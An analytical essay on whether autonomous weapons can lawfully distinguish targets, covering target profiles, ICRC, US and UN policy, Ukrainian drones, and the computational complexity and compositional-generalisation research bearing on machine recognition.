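The defenders concede most on proportionality. Schmitt and Thurnher think software could estimate civilian harm from a weapon's blast, the buildings nearby and the likely number of people inside. Military advantage is harder to judge because it changes with the war; a command post, for example, is worth more at the outset than when the enemy is in disarray. Heller agrees, but sees no reason to think soldiers judge it better, and adds that more accurate weapons leave less civilian harm to weigh. Suchman's two meanings of precision imply that accuracy helps only if the weapon has selected the right person.

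### Which soldier sets the standard

Heller mainly objects that critics compare machines with an idealised human who sees accurately, reasons calmly and acts as he intends. In his version of the toy-gun case, the soldier is a new recruit who has not slept for thirty-six hours and recently saw a close friend killed. The fighting around him is hot and noisy, and the boys are fifteen. He has the human ability to recognise play, but Heller thinks the soldier is very likely to make a serious mistake.

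Research on human error gives this view some support. Trabucco and Heller report that friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American armoured vehicles lost in Operation Desert Storm in 1991. In one experiment they cite, people holding a gun were more likely to see guns in other people's hands. They also cite an analysis that attributes nearly half of the civilian casualties in Afghanistan to misidentification. These findings show that the human standard is lower than critics might assume, but they do not measure machines, so they cannot show that any machine meets that standard.

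The charge also does not fit every critic. Heller says that most critics who argue from consequences accept his test of whether machines can comply with the law at least as well as human soldiers. Yet Amoroso and Tamburrini, whom he quotes in support, set the standard at a "competent and conscientious human soldier", not an exhausted recruit. Sharkey does not demand perfection either. He asks machines to match what soldiers can do, while Heller points to what soldiers actually do under stress.

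| Author | Standard the machine must meet | What the standard can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Sharkey | What human soldiers can do | How often soldiers fall short of it |
| Arkin | How soldiers behave in real wars | Errors that better training or rest would prevent |
| Schmitt and Thurnher | What the law already asks of weapons that people operate | Differences in how people and machines fail |
| Heller | Real soldiers, with their biases and fatigue | The gap between average and good practice |
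| Wood | A soldier with similar information, or the other weapons available | Alternatives that the commander has left out |

The choice of which soldiers to compare with a machine can reverse the result. Suppose, using invented figures, that exhausted recruits wrongly fire on 10 of every 100 civilian vehicles, a rested and well-trained crew on 2, and a machine on 5. The machine does better than the recruits but much worse than the trained crew. Both Heller and Wood argue that the duty to take precautions would oblige an army to use a machine that harmed fewer civilians. The same duty would oblige the army to send the trained crew if it feasibly could. For a decision about a particular attack, the relevant standard is therefore the best option the army has, which may be a person using the machine's sensors. Experiments on human reviewers can test whether such a person would catch the machine's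 mistakes.

The agreement among these defenders is weaker evidence than it might be, because Heller co-wrote *Beyond the Ban* and Wood thanks both Heller and Trabucco for their suggestions. Trabucco and Heller acknowledge that nobody had systematically compared machines with soldiers, and call their own comparison "impressionistic". They propose that researchers list the tasks each legal rule requires, assess people and machines on every task, and estimate how far each could improve. Researchers would need to record the pattern of errors as well as the rate, because different crews tend to make different mistakes, while copies of one classifier will tend to repeat the same mistake, such as misidentifying trucks that carry pipes.

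## The view that targets and settings must be kept narrow

A third position combines parts of the other two. Its supporters hold that software can perceive well enough to attack on its own only when people have first restricted the kind of target, the place, the duration and the expected surroundings. They think a person has to judge everything else.

Supporters of narrow limits argue that a classifier's error rate depends on its setting as much as on its software, because it can only misidentify things it encounters. A radar-seeking missile encounters few signals that resemble a hostile air-defence radar, whereas a drone over a town encounters pipes, ladders, tripods and rifles, which it could mistake for one another. Each restriction on targets or settings removes some of the things the weapon could confuse with its target. Restrictions also make testing more informative, because engineers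 can test a weapon against most of what it will encounter in an empty desert but not in a town. Searching for one known target is also computationally easier than working out what an unfamiliar scene contains.

Both other camps accept part of this view. Suchman exempts guns that respond to incoming missiles, and Arkin would confine robots to specialised missions. Schmitt and Thurnher defend the use of weapons that cannot recognise civilians only in places where there are no civilians.

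### Target profiles

The most useful concept behind this view is the target profile, the set of conditions that makes a sensor-triggered weapon fire. It comes from a 2019 paper by Richard Moyes for Article 36, a British non-profit group that works on weapons policy. People who use a mine or a missile-defence system specify a kind of target, and sensors determine where and when the force falls. With a rifle or an ordinary bomb, a person chooses the place and time after judging that the target is there.

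A common profile for an anti-personnel mine is a weight of more than 10 kilograms on a pressure plate. The designers had enemy soldiers in mind, but the sensor can measure only weight, so children and goats fit the profile too. Even an anti-vehicle mine, which may need more than 150 kilograms, could be set off by someone on foot. Researchers at Loughborough University, whose work Article 36 cites, found that a skipping child can press down harder than that.

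A profile describes a pattern of sensor data, while the law defines a target by what an object is or how people use it. A profile can closely match a legal target, as when a torpedo is set to detect the sound of one particular enemy ship, but Article 36 calls a profile "always only an approximation of intent". The weapon does not distinguish between intended and unintended objects that fit the profile. The longer it operates and the more objects it encounters, the more likely it is to strike something its user did not mean to hit.

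### A tank and a tractor

Some anti-tank munitions already detect targets by a combination of heat and shape. A 2010 legal commentary that Article 36 quotes names two, the SMArt 155 and BONUS, and says it is not known how their target profiles have been compared with those of ordinary civilian objects.

A target profile might require an engine at least 30°C warmer than the ground, on an object six to ten metres long and about three metres wide. A tank that has been driving would match, and so would a large tractor that has been ploughing and is now pulling a short trailer. The profile would miss a tank that has stood cold under a net since dawn.

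In an example with invented figures, ten tanks are in the area, the profile fits 90% of tanks and 20% of tractors, and the weapon strikes one of the matching vehicles at random. The chance of hitting a tank is the number of matching tanks divided by the number of all matching vehicles. A tighter profile that also requires a turret outline might fit 60% of tanks and only 2% of tractors.

| Chance that the strike hits a tank | No tractors | 5 tractors | 90 tractors at harvest |
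|---|---|---|---|
| Loose profile | 100% | 90% | 33% |
| Tight profile | 100% | 98% | 77% |

Within each row, the weapon stays the same and only the surroundings change. Tightening the profile helps a great deal at harvest, but it makes the weapon miss four tanks in ten instead of one. An army that is losing ground to those tanks will be tempted to loosen the profile again.

Limits on time and on the number of strikes matter for the same reason. If tractors keep arriving, a weapon that circles for a day will encounter more of them than one that circles for ten minutes. At harvest, a weapon free to attack everything that fits the loose profile would destroy nine tanks and eighteen tractors. If it had only one shot, it could destroy at most one tractor.

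The commander therefore has to know what else fits the profile. Article 36 argues that testers who have tried such a weapon only on armoured vehicles should not tell commanders that it attacks only armoured vehicles. Machine learning makes other matches harder to identify, because nobody may be able to say which features trigger recognition, and the objects that trigger it by mistake may not look like tanks to a person. The paper suggests banning profiles that nobody can adequately understand, profiles that change while the weapon is in use, and profiles that represent people.

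An engineer might instead add exceptions, so that the weapon does not fire if it detects a red cross. Article 36 is wary of this because the law presumes that things are civilian unless there is evidence otherwise, whereas a list of exceptions leaves civilians to make themselves recognisable. The weapon might not recognise an ambulance that is a plain van with mud over its markings. Commanders might also send the weapon into places they would otherwise have avoided, because they trust it not to fire on protected people. This last concern would not apply if they were going to use the weapon anyway. The paper therefore proposes that commanders should never count on such exceptions when they estimate the harm to civilians.

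### The Red Cross position

The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to apply force directly against people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on the type of target, the duration, scale and geographic scope of operation, and the situations of use, such as keeping the weapons away from civilians. It also recommends human supervision and the ability to switch the weapon off in time.

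The practical argument for the ban on targeting people is that a person's status can change in a moment, as when a rifleman drops his weapon, and that civilians can look or behave like fighters. Better perception would weaken this argument. The moral argument is that a machine should not reduce anyone, soldier or civilian, to a pattern of data and then kill them for fitting it. This objection would still apply to a perfect classifier, so it is not evidence of what machines can recognise.

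The wording still permits a weapon to destroy a tank with its crew inside while forbidding it to shoot one sentry. The distinction makes more sense in terms of what the sensors have to establish. An enemy tank is a military objective whether or not anyone is in it, but the sentry is a lawful target only if he has not surrendered or been wounded. This reasoning is weaker for the tank's crew, who may be trying to surrender.

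In August 2026 the ICRC asked states to restrict the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. This would rule out autonomous attacks on the pickup on the dirt road, even if it were carrying a machine gun, because a pickup becomes a military objective through its use. Lawful autonomous weapons would therefore be of little use to an army in a war fought largely from pickups.

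### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

American policy leaves the choice of limits to the armed forces. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09*, dated 25 January 2023, directs designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when using force. The Cove, an Australian Army site for professional education, describes the directive as the rule under which the United States operates.

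The directive also requires realistic testing. Weapons must complete their attacks within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask for further input. Article 36 wants limits of this kind, but the directive sets no maximum time or area and does not confine autonomous weapons to particular targets. A Pentagon official quoted by Breaking Defense said the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the new version missed a chance to clear up ambiguities in the old one, including the phrase about human judgment.

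The phrase is defensible because the appropriate level of human judgment for a gun that has seconds to stop a missile differs from the level for a drone above a market, and one fixed standard would suit at least one of them badly. But nobody outside the Pentagon can use the phrase to tell whether a given weapon breaks the rule. The directive also excludes mines, which are the clearest example of a weapon with a target profile. It excludes systems that are not weapons as well, which seems to leave out software that only proposes targets.

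A dispute in February 2026 was partly about this freedom. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might be critical to national defence, but that today's frontier models were not reliable enough to power them. He said Anthropic had offered to help improve their reliability, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

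The Pentagon answered that it did not want to develop autonomous weapons that worked without human involvement, but that it must be free to use the model for all lawful purposes. It then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The dispute was therefore mainly about who sets the limit. "All lawful purposes" would have been a loose limit, since American policy does not forbid autonomous weapons. Amodei's statement gave no error rates, so it is only a developer's judgement of its own product, but it is informative because it went against the developer's commercial interest. It also concerned general-purpose models, so it does not apply to a radar-seeking missile with a narrow target profile.

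### What the UN talks produced

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which takes decisions by consensus. A December 2025 draft by its expert group, the GGE on LAWS, came close to this view. It would have limited the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon could make by itself. It would also have restricted these weapons to military objects within a defined perimeter, and stopped them from significantly changing their own mission settings without human intervention.

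The group adopted its final report in early September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply. Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes that weakened it, and the final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Only weeks earlier, the ICRC (2026) had said that requirements for these four properties help give practical effect to the ban on indiscriminate attacks. A commander would also need these properties to know which objects a profile fits.

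States disagree even about what the remaining wording means. Turkey said for the record that "control and human judgment" sets no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control of a weapon, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations.

At the convention's review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a rule book, but the proposal failed. Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that states agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible instrument by 2028. A News reported that the expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding, and that 163 states had backed negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October. Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported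 in March. At the end of 2026, the convention had produced no binding rule that confined autonomous weapons to narrow targets or settings.

### Ukrainian drones and the strike command

Ukrainian companies such as The Fourth Law build modules that take over a small attack drone's final approach, because jamming often cuts the radio link near the target. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a vehicle on the video feed, locks the software onto it and orders the strike. The software then tracks the vehicle and steers the drone into it, even if the link fails.

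Article 36 puts weapons of this type in a separate category, because a person has assessed the sensor data and chosen the specific object. The software has to track a vehicle rather than decide whether it is hostile, so it needs no general profile of a Russian truck. The short flight after the lock also limits the area and time in which something can change. There is still a risk if a civilian car pulls alongside. The tracker may jump to that car, and if the link has failed, nobody can call off the strike.

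The practice is not a fixed limit, and as early as 2023 other Ukrainian developers were describing drones that chose their own targets. Ukraine has nevertheless favoured limits in its diplomacy. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) lists it among the states that supported or would have accepted a binding protocol.

### Whether the limits would hold

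Critics who want a complete ban expect narrow limits to erode, and the war in Ukraine shows how that could happen. Drones there automate the last few hundred metres of an attack because of jamming. If jamming reaches further, armies will have a reason to let drones lock on from further away, and then to let them search a stretch of road for any vehicle that fits a profile. Each step is small and saves soldiers' lives, but after the last one, the drone chooses the target instead of the pilot.

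Older rules on mines give some evidence for this worry. The convention requires armies to place certain landmines only in marked areas that soldiers monitor, with fences or other barriers to keep civilians out. But the setting can widen without anyone deciding to widen it, because, as Article 36 notes, fences decay and monitors may have to flee while the mines keep working.

The ICRC draws hope from earlier bans that states agreed before the harm was widespread, on certain exploding bullets in 1868 and later on blinding lasers. These bans show that states can give up a weapon early, but they are weaker evidence about drones, because an army has more to lose by giving up a weapon that still works when the enemy jams its radio. Limits built into the weapon should be more durable than limits set by orders, since a drone that disables itself after ten minutes cannot search all day, although an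 army that controls the software can extend that time.

### What the limits would cost

Defenders of machine targeting object that narrow limits leave civilians less protected. Their best example is Wood's command post, where a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would rule out his small armed drone and leave the commander with the guided bomb, which would kill more civilians. Russia made the argument more generally in September 2026. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate said that autonomous weapons had "big advantages" that could significantly reduce harm. He offered no measurements, and his government was opposing any new restriction on the weapons.

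Wood's example is the more serious one, but a commander with a working radio link has another choice, which is to have a person look through the small drone's camera and decide whether the object in someone's hand is a mop or a rifle. How much protection that adds depends on how often the person notices the machine's mistakes. If jamming has cut the link, the commander may have to choose between the bomb, the autonomous drone and no attack, and the ban could then lead to more deaths. But without the link, nobody can correct the drone if more of the people in the building are cleaners and clerks than the commander believed.

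## Whether the number of distinguishable features makes recognition intractable

The heat-and-shape profile for a tank had only three or four conditions, so engineers could test most of the cases that mattered. A system that must recognise any vehicle in any weather faces far more cases, because each new condition multiplies them. This kind of growth is the usual reason a problem is computationally intractable, and Sharkey suspected that human-level discrimination might be such a problem. Several mathematical results and a growing number of experiments are relevant to his suspicion, but none tests it directly.

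### How fast the cases multiply

Suppose a system describes vehicles by yes-or-no features, such as whether a vehicle has an open bed, a long object in the bed, or people in the back. Each added feature doubles the number of combinations the system can distinguish, so twenty features give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations.

The conditions in which a camera sees the vehicle combine in the same way. Ten conditions, such as viewing angle, light, load and cover, with only four values each give 4¹⁰ combinations, again 1,048,576. At 100 training images per combination, engineers would need about 105 million images. The 150,000 images that people labelled for Maven's first training set would cover 1,500 combinations. An eleventh condition with four values would raise the requirement to about 419 million.

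Situation assessment adds another kind of growth, because the system must also work out which objects belong together. A pickup, two motorcycles and a man with a spade could be one armed group, or a delivery passing a farmer. Each object is either in a given group or out of it, so *n* objects have 2ⁿ possible groups, counting the empty group.

| Objects in view | Possible groupings | Time to check them all at a billion a second |
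|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | About a millionth of a second |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | About a second |
| 60 | 1.15 × 10¹⁸ | About 37 years |
| 100 | 1.27 × 10³⁰ | About 40 trillion years |

A huge number of possibilities does not by itself make a problem hard. A list of 100 names has about 10¹⁵⁸ possible orders, yet a computer can sort it with fewer than 600 comparisons, because each comparison rules out a vast number of orders. Recognition, like any other problem, is intractable only if no method can skip enough of the possibilities.

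### Three methods that met the same growth

Leonid Perlovsky, who worked at Harvard and the US Air Force Research Laboratory, has long argued that combinatorial growth caused one recognition method after another to fail. Perlovsky and Ilin (2010) describe this history in three stages in *Grounded Symbols in the Brain Computational Foundations for Perceptual Symbol System*.

In the 1960s, researchers hoped that a program could learn to recognise anything if they gave it enough examples. They found that the number needed was often combinatorially large, because the examples had to cover each object at every angle and in combination with other objects. In the 1970s, Marvin Minsky and others proposed writing the knowledge down as rules instead. This worked well when the people writing the rules could settle every aspect of the problem in advance, but when things varied, rules came to depend on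 other rules. For example, a rule that a pickup with a long object is a gun truck needs an exception for pipes, which needs its own exception for pipes that fighters have turned into rocket tubes.

Model-based systems followed in the 1980s. Engineers gave the program an adjustable model of, say, a truck, and the program computed the position, angle and size that best fitted the image. But the model had to be fitted only to the pixels that belonged to the truck, and the program had not yet identified them. If each of *N* signals could belong to any of *M* models, there were M^N ways to assign them. Earlier systems had faced this growth in the number of examples and then in the number of rules, and model-based systems faced it in the amount of computation.

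Some of the paper's figures are wrong, but the errors do not affect its argument, because the correct numbers are also too large for any computer to work through. For an image of 10,000 pixels and five models, the paper gives the number of assignments as 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, when 5¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ is about 10⁶⁹⁹⁰. It also says that 100 elements have 100¹⁰⁰ combinations, but that is the number of ways to assign 100 signals to 100 models. The number of groupings is 2¹⁰⁰, which is much smaller. The paper's attempt to trace the growth to Gödel's theorems is more doubtful, because those theorems concern what a formal system can prove, not how many cases a recognition program has to examine.

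Perlovsky's remedy, dynamic logic, starts with vague models that fit almost every signal a little. The program then sharpens the models and the assignments of signals to models together, without listing the alternatives. In one test, it took 22 steps and about a billion operations to find three curves, shaped like smiles and frowns, in noise two to three times as strong as the signal. Perlovsky and Ilin present this as an escape from combinatorial growth, but they are assessing their own invention, and they accept that it would probably fail if the noise were ten times stronger. Fast methods of this sort usually cannot guarantee finding the best answer.

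They also apply it to learning situations from objects the program has already recognised. An office has a chair, a desk and a computer, but irrelevant objects, such as a scratch on the wall or a branch outside the window, far outnumber the relevant ones. Their program represents a situation by one probability for each object it knows, so 1,000 known objects take 1,000 numbers, whereas a full table of which objects occur together would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries.

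This simplification loses information that matters more in war than in an office. The program estimates only which objects are present. Men, spades, sacks and a road are present both when a crew mends a pothole and when fighters bury a bomb, so the two situations could produce nearly the same list of probabilities. To tell them apart, a program has to represent who is doing what and in which order, which brings back some of the combinations the list avoided.

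### What NP-completeness means

Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. If the time grows like 2ⁿ, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can efficiently check a proposed solution, even if finding one seems to take much longer. In the knapsack problem, a standard example, a hiker has a set of items, each with a value and a size, and wants to know whether some selection fits in the bag and is worth at least a certain amount. The hiker can check a proposed selection by adding up its values and sizes, but may have to try a great many selections to find one that works.

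A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and if a computer can efficiently translate every other problem in NP into it. An efficient method for one NP-complete problem would therefore solve them all. Nobody has found such a method in more than fifty years of trying, so most computer scientists treat these problems as intractable, although there is no proof that they are.

"Intractable" describes the difficulty of finding exact answers to the hardest cases as the problem grows. A problem can be intractable in this sense even if most cases are easy, approximate answers take little computation, or the cases that arise in practice are small enough to solve.

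### Matching a pattern against an image

John Tsotsos, a computer scientist in Toronto, applied these ideas to vision. In *The Complexity of Perceptual Search Tasks* (1989), he asked how computationally hard it is to find a target in a picture, a task psychologists often give their subjects.

In his matching problem, a program has a goal image, such as a picture of a truck, and a test image. It has to say whether some set of pixels in the test image matches the goal well enough. The program may leave pixels out, because leaves or another vehicle may cover part of the truck. Each pixel, *x*, has a correlation score, which measures how strongly the two images agree there, and a difference score, which measures how far they disagree. The question is whether there is a set of pixels for which

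Σ corr(*x*) ≥ θ and Σ diff(*x*) ≤ φ,

where θ is the agreement required and φ is the disagreement allowed. Adding a pixel to the set usually raises both totals, so the program can't simply take every pixel or only the best few. A patch of 100 by 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ sets of pixels, or about 10³⁰¹⁰.

Tsotsos proved that finding a target in an image is NP-complete in the size of the image if the program works purely from the bottom up, without using knowledge of the target to guide its search. He attributed the difficulty entirely to the program's lack of an efficient way to predict which pixels belong to an object. When the program can use knowledge of the target, search time grows only in proportion to the number of items in the image. A drone looking for a white pickup of known size can check each vehicle-sized object once, so a road with twice as many vehicles takes twice as long to search.

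He concluded that researchers should abandon purely bottom-up schemes for fully general vision and reshape the problem into one that a machine can solve. This is a mathematical argument for giving a machine a specific task, and it is consistent with the case for narrow targets. Harpy's library of hostile radars is the kind of target knowledge that makes a task specific.

But the contrast is less relevant to lawful targeting than it seems. Almost every military system has some knowledge of what it is looking for, so nobody would build the machine that the NP-complete case describes. The easy case covers finding a pickup but not determining whether the men in it are fighters. An order to report anything threatening in a valley falls somewhere between the two cases, because the software has some information about what threats look like but no single target to compare with the image.

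### Packing a knapsack with pixels

To prove a problem NP-complete, a mathematician shows that a known NP-complete problem can be rewritten as a case of it. Rensink's *A New Proof of the NP-Completeness of Visual Match* (1989) does this for visual matching, using the knapsack problem, and its proof is simpler than Tsotsos's earlier one.

The proof turns each item for the knapsack into one pixel, in an image that is one pixel high. Every pixel holds a row of measurements, each 0 or 1, with one block for value and another for size. Take an item worth 3 with a size of 2, in a problem where no item is worth more than 5 or larger than 4:

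| | Value block | Size block |
|---|---|---|
| Test image | 1 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 |
| Goal image | 1 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |

The program computes the correlation at this pixel by multiplying the two rows entry by entry and adding the results, which gives 3, the item's value. It computes the difference by subtracting one row from the other and adding up the gaps, which gives 2, the item's size. Choosing pixels with a total correlation of at least θ and a total difference of at most φ is therefore the same task as choosing items worth at least θ that fit in a bag of size φ. An efficient method for matching images would also solve the knapsack problem efficiently. The matching problem is also in NP, because a computer can easily check a proposed set of pixels, so it is NP-complete.

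The translation has a weakness that Rensink does not discuss. An item worth a million needs a million measurements at its pixel, so the translation is efficient only when the values and sizes are small, and knapsack problems with small numbers are easy. This can be fixed because his definition lets a measurement be any whole number. A measurement of 1,000 in both images adds a million to the correlation and nothing to the difference, so a few large measurements can replace a long row of ones. The theorem still holds, but the hard cases are images whose measurements can be extremely large.

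### What the hard cases leave out

Real cameras do not produce such images, because an ordinary colour camera records three numbers between 0 and 255 at each pixel. For a patch of 100 by 100 pixels, the total difference can't exceed 7.65 million. A program can go through the pixels one at a time and keep the best correlation found so far for every possible total difference. This method takes about 77 billion simple steps, which an ordinary computer can finish in minutes, and gives the exact answer without examining 10³⁰¹⁰ sets.

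This is an instance of a general objection to Tsotsos's argument. In *Unbounded visual search is not both biologically plausible and NP-Complete*, the computer scientist Paul Kube (1991) pointed out that the knapsack problem has efficient solutions in certain circumstances. Tsotsos accepted that these solutions were valid, but replied that they rely on steps with no counterpart in the brain and that their running times don't resemble human response times. The reply may save his account of human vision, but it doesn't show that a weapon can't match images, because a weapon doesn't have to work like a brain.

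The result is weakened further by approximation, since efficient methods for the knapsack problem can guarantee a selection worth at least 99% of the best one. An engineer who has set θ by trial and error has no reason to care about the last 1%. Under the theorem, the program can also pick pixels scattered anywhere in the image, but the visible parts of a truck mostly lie close together, so a program can search rectangles instead. A patch of 100 by 100 pixels contains about 25.5 million rectangles, and a computer can check them all. Scattered pixels matter for a truck behind branches, but a program can find the right rectangle first and then handle the branches inside it.

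Interpreting line drawings is hard in the worst case but can be fast in typical cases. *Random Polyhedral Scenes* (Solbach, Voland and colleagues, 2018) summarises the main results. In 1985, Kirousis and Papadimitriou proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether every line in a drawing of flat-sided solids can be consistently labelled as a particular kind of edge. The problem can be solved efficiently if the solids' edges run in only three directions, at right angles to one another. In the 1990s, Parodi and colleagues generated random scenes and measured how long a program took to label them. With a blind search, the time grew exponentially even in the median case, but it grew only in proportion to the number of corners when the search used knowledge of how solids meet at corners.

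That success was partly luck, because randomly generated scenes seldom contained the arrangements that are hard to label. But the blind search failed on similar scenes, so the success came mostly from knowledge of the task.

A drone can also make the problem easier by moving. Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos (2016), in *Revisiting Active Perception*, describe a robot that, when it cannot find a knife on a cluttered table, changes its viewpoint or moves the bowl hiding the knife. A drone could circle the pickup until the open end of the pipe comes into view. Solbach and colleagues leave open whether extra views would remove the worst-case difficulty for line drawings, but for a particular truck, one more view may be enough.

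### How a neural network can skip most combinations

The theorems about matching and labelling concern search, whereas the figure of 105 million training images concerns learning. A neural network may not need an example of every combination, because it can learn parts that the combinations share.

A network turns an image into a long list of numbers, which engineers treat as a point in space. Suppose that changing day to night always moves the point by the same amount in the same direction, whatever the vehicle, and that each of the other conditions has its own direction. The network can then represent a combination it has never seen by adding up the moves for its parts. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) calls this linear factorisation. If *k* conditions have *n* values each, *n* × *k* components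 can describe all *n*ᵏ combinations. For ten conditions with four values each, 40 components can describe 1,048,576 combinations.

The number of training combinations can shrink in the same way. Engineers could start from one combination, such as an empty pickup seen from directly above at noon, and then change one condition at a time. Ten conditions with four possible values each would require 31 combinations, the starting one plus three for each condition. In general, *k* conditions with *n* values each require 1 + *k*(*n* − 1) combinations. At 100 images per combination, the training set would shrink from 105 million images to 3,100.

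The figure of 31 assumes an ideal case in which the network already arranges images this way and engineers train only the last stage, which assigns labels to the points. Training the network to produce that arrangement may take far more data.

Uselis and colleagues also prove a result in the other direction. They require a classifier to be able to represent every combination, to label all of them correctly after training on any permitted sample, and to give the same answers whichever of those samples it was trained on. For conditions with two values and a standard method of training, they show that a network can meet these requirements only if it has the additive structure, with the directions for different conditions at right angles. Engineers can measure how closely a network matches that structure. But the theory treats an image as a list of properties, and Uselis and colleagues acknowledge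 that this does not capture how objects relate. The list "man, rifle, truck" fits both a man aiming a rifle from the truck and a man loading a captured rifle into it.

### Experiments on unseen combinations

A fair experiment has to keep the test combinations out of training. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) defines such a test as one in which training and testing share no combination of relevant factors. For example, the network may have seen small things, cubes and blue things in training, but never a small blue cube.

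Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, ran experiments of this kind on simple images, such as coloured digits and computer-drawn shapes. They varied two labelled properties at a time and trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, on only some pairs of values. In the basic version, each property had three values, and the network saw six of the nine possible pairs. It was almost perfect on new images of those six, but on the three unseen pairs its accuracy fell by between 27% and 95%, depending on the set of images (about 78% for handwritten digits). In every set, though, accuracy on at least one of the two properties fell by only 3% to 17%.

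The researchers then tested whether more data would help. With only three of the nine pairs in training, they increased the number of images from 7,500 to 30,000 in two of the image sets, and further in others. Accuracy on unseen pairs still fell by 60% to 80%. Adding new pairs worked much better than adding images of the same ones:

| Share of combinations in training | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
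|---|---|
| Under 10% | About the level of guessing |
| 25% to 75% | 60% to 80% |
| 75% to 100% | Above 90% on most sets of images |

These conditions favoured the network because the researchers used the test results to pick its best version. An army can't do that for combinations it has not yet encountered.

If the pattern held for ten conditions with four values each, a network would need to see more than 786,000 combinations before it became reliable on the rest, but nobody has shown that it does. Uselis and colleagues suspected that more properties would make the task harder, but in their 2026 experiments on artificial data, the helpful additive structure became more likely to appear as the number of properties grew. The two findings suggest opposite effects, and we can't tell from the number of combinations which matters more for recognizing a truck on a road.

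Large networks pretrained on vast image collections do better than one trained from scratch. In the 2025 tests, the best identified some properties with more than 90% accuracy after seeing only two combinations for each value, though none was perfect. CLIP, which learns from images and their captions, was strongest on colour, and DINOv2, which learns from images alone, was strongest on shape. The 2026 paper measured how much of each network's internal variation the additive structure explained. Scores were between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 is a perfect fit and a random baseline reached 0.12 to 0.42. Networks with higher scores also did better on unseen combinations.

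Research on image generators suggests the same. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports that the number of distinct combinations in training mattered more than the number of images. Distance from the training data may matter too. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) distinguishes between test combinations that differ from the nearest training example by one factor and those that differ by two, and treats the two-factor combinations as the more informative test. For example, if a pickup in snow differs from the nearest training image by one factor, a pickup in snow with a stovepipe through its roof differs by two.

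All these experiments concern properties of the objects in an image. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) distinguishes new combinations of features from new combinations of objects, and notes that researchers have seldom studied how the methods it reviews perform on new combinations of objects. This matters for targeting because the pickup, the motorcycles and the man with the spade may each be easy to recognise even if their combination is new. The experiments also used toy images and fairly small networks. They show that a network can fail badly on familiar parts in a new arrangement, but they don't give an error rate for the largest current models or for military imagery.

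### When an opponent chooses the case

Rare cases that engineers can often ignore in other software matter in war. Few customers will mind if a program that sorts photographs fails on one picture in a thousand, but the rare case for a targeting system may be an ambulance with mattresses on its roof. An opponent who learns which cases the software gets wrong can also make them common.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier misclassifies 2% of vehicles with familiar combinations of features and 60% of those with unfamiliar ones, and that only 1% of vehicles have unfamiliar ones. Its overall error rate is about 2.6%. If the enemy discovers that hay bales and a tarpaulin make an unfamiliar combination, it can put them on all its trucks, and the classifier will then misclassify 60% of those trucks. The 2.6% figure would no longer predict the classifier's error rate, even though the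 software hasn't changed.

Civilians suffer from this in two ways. An army that is failing to detect most of the enemy's trucks will be tempted to lower the score at which the system flags a vehicle, which will also flag more farmers carrying hay. War also produces unfamiliar combinations of features that no opponent designed, because people who are fleeing load their vehicles with whatever they have. A family's truck with stovepipes and tent poles tied along the side may look more like a rocket launcher than like anything else in the training images.

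The opponent can exploit an ordinary gap in the training data and does not need to construct one of the hard cases in Tsotsos's theorem, which would be almost impossible with real cameras. So the presence of an enemy does little to strengthen the argument from NP-completeness, but it makes the weakness that Uselis and colleagues measured much more serious. It also supports Suchman's observation that people in combat work to defeat any assumption about how they will behave.

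An opponent's options are limited because he has to find a combination of features that fools the software, perhaps by capturing a drone or watching which trucks drones don't attack, and the disguised truck must still be able to do its job. The army can also retrain the software once it notices the disguise. Soldiers fall for disguises too, so a machine's failure on hay bales counts against it only if soldiers would have done better or noticed the disguise sooner.

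### A question that no program can always answer

In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) make a different argument, about problems that no computer can solve in every case, however long it runs. They build it from the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whom to save from a runaway trolley. They see their argument as support for Sharkey's critical view.

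In the paper's story, an engineer with a criminal past delivers new software for a railway switch. The software may contain a hidden instruction to send a trolley into a group of workers. She hands over the complete code, and a robot guard has to release her if the software is safe for every possible input and hold her if it is not. The code determines the one right answer, but the paper proves that no program can always find it.

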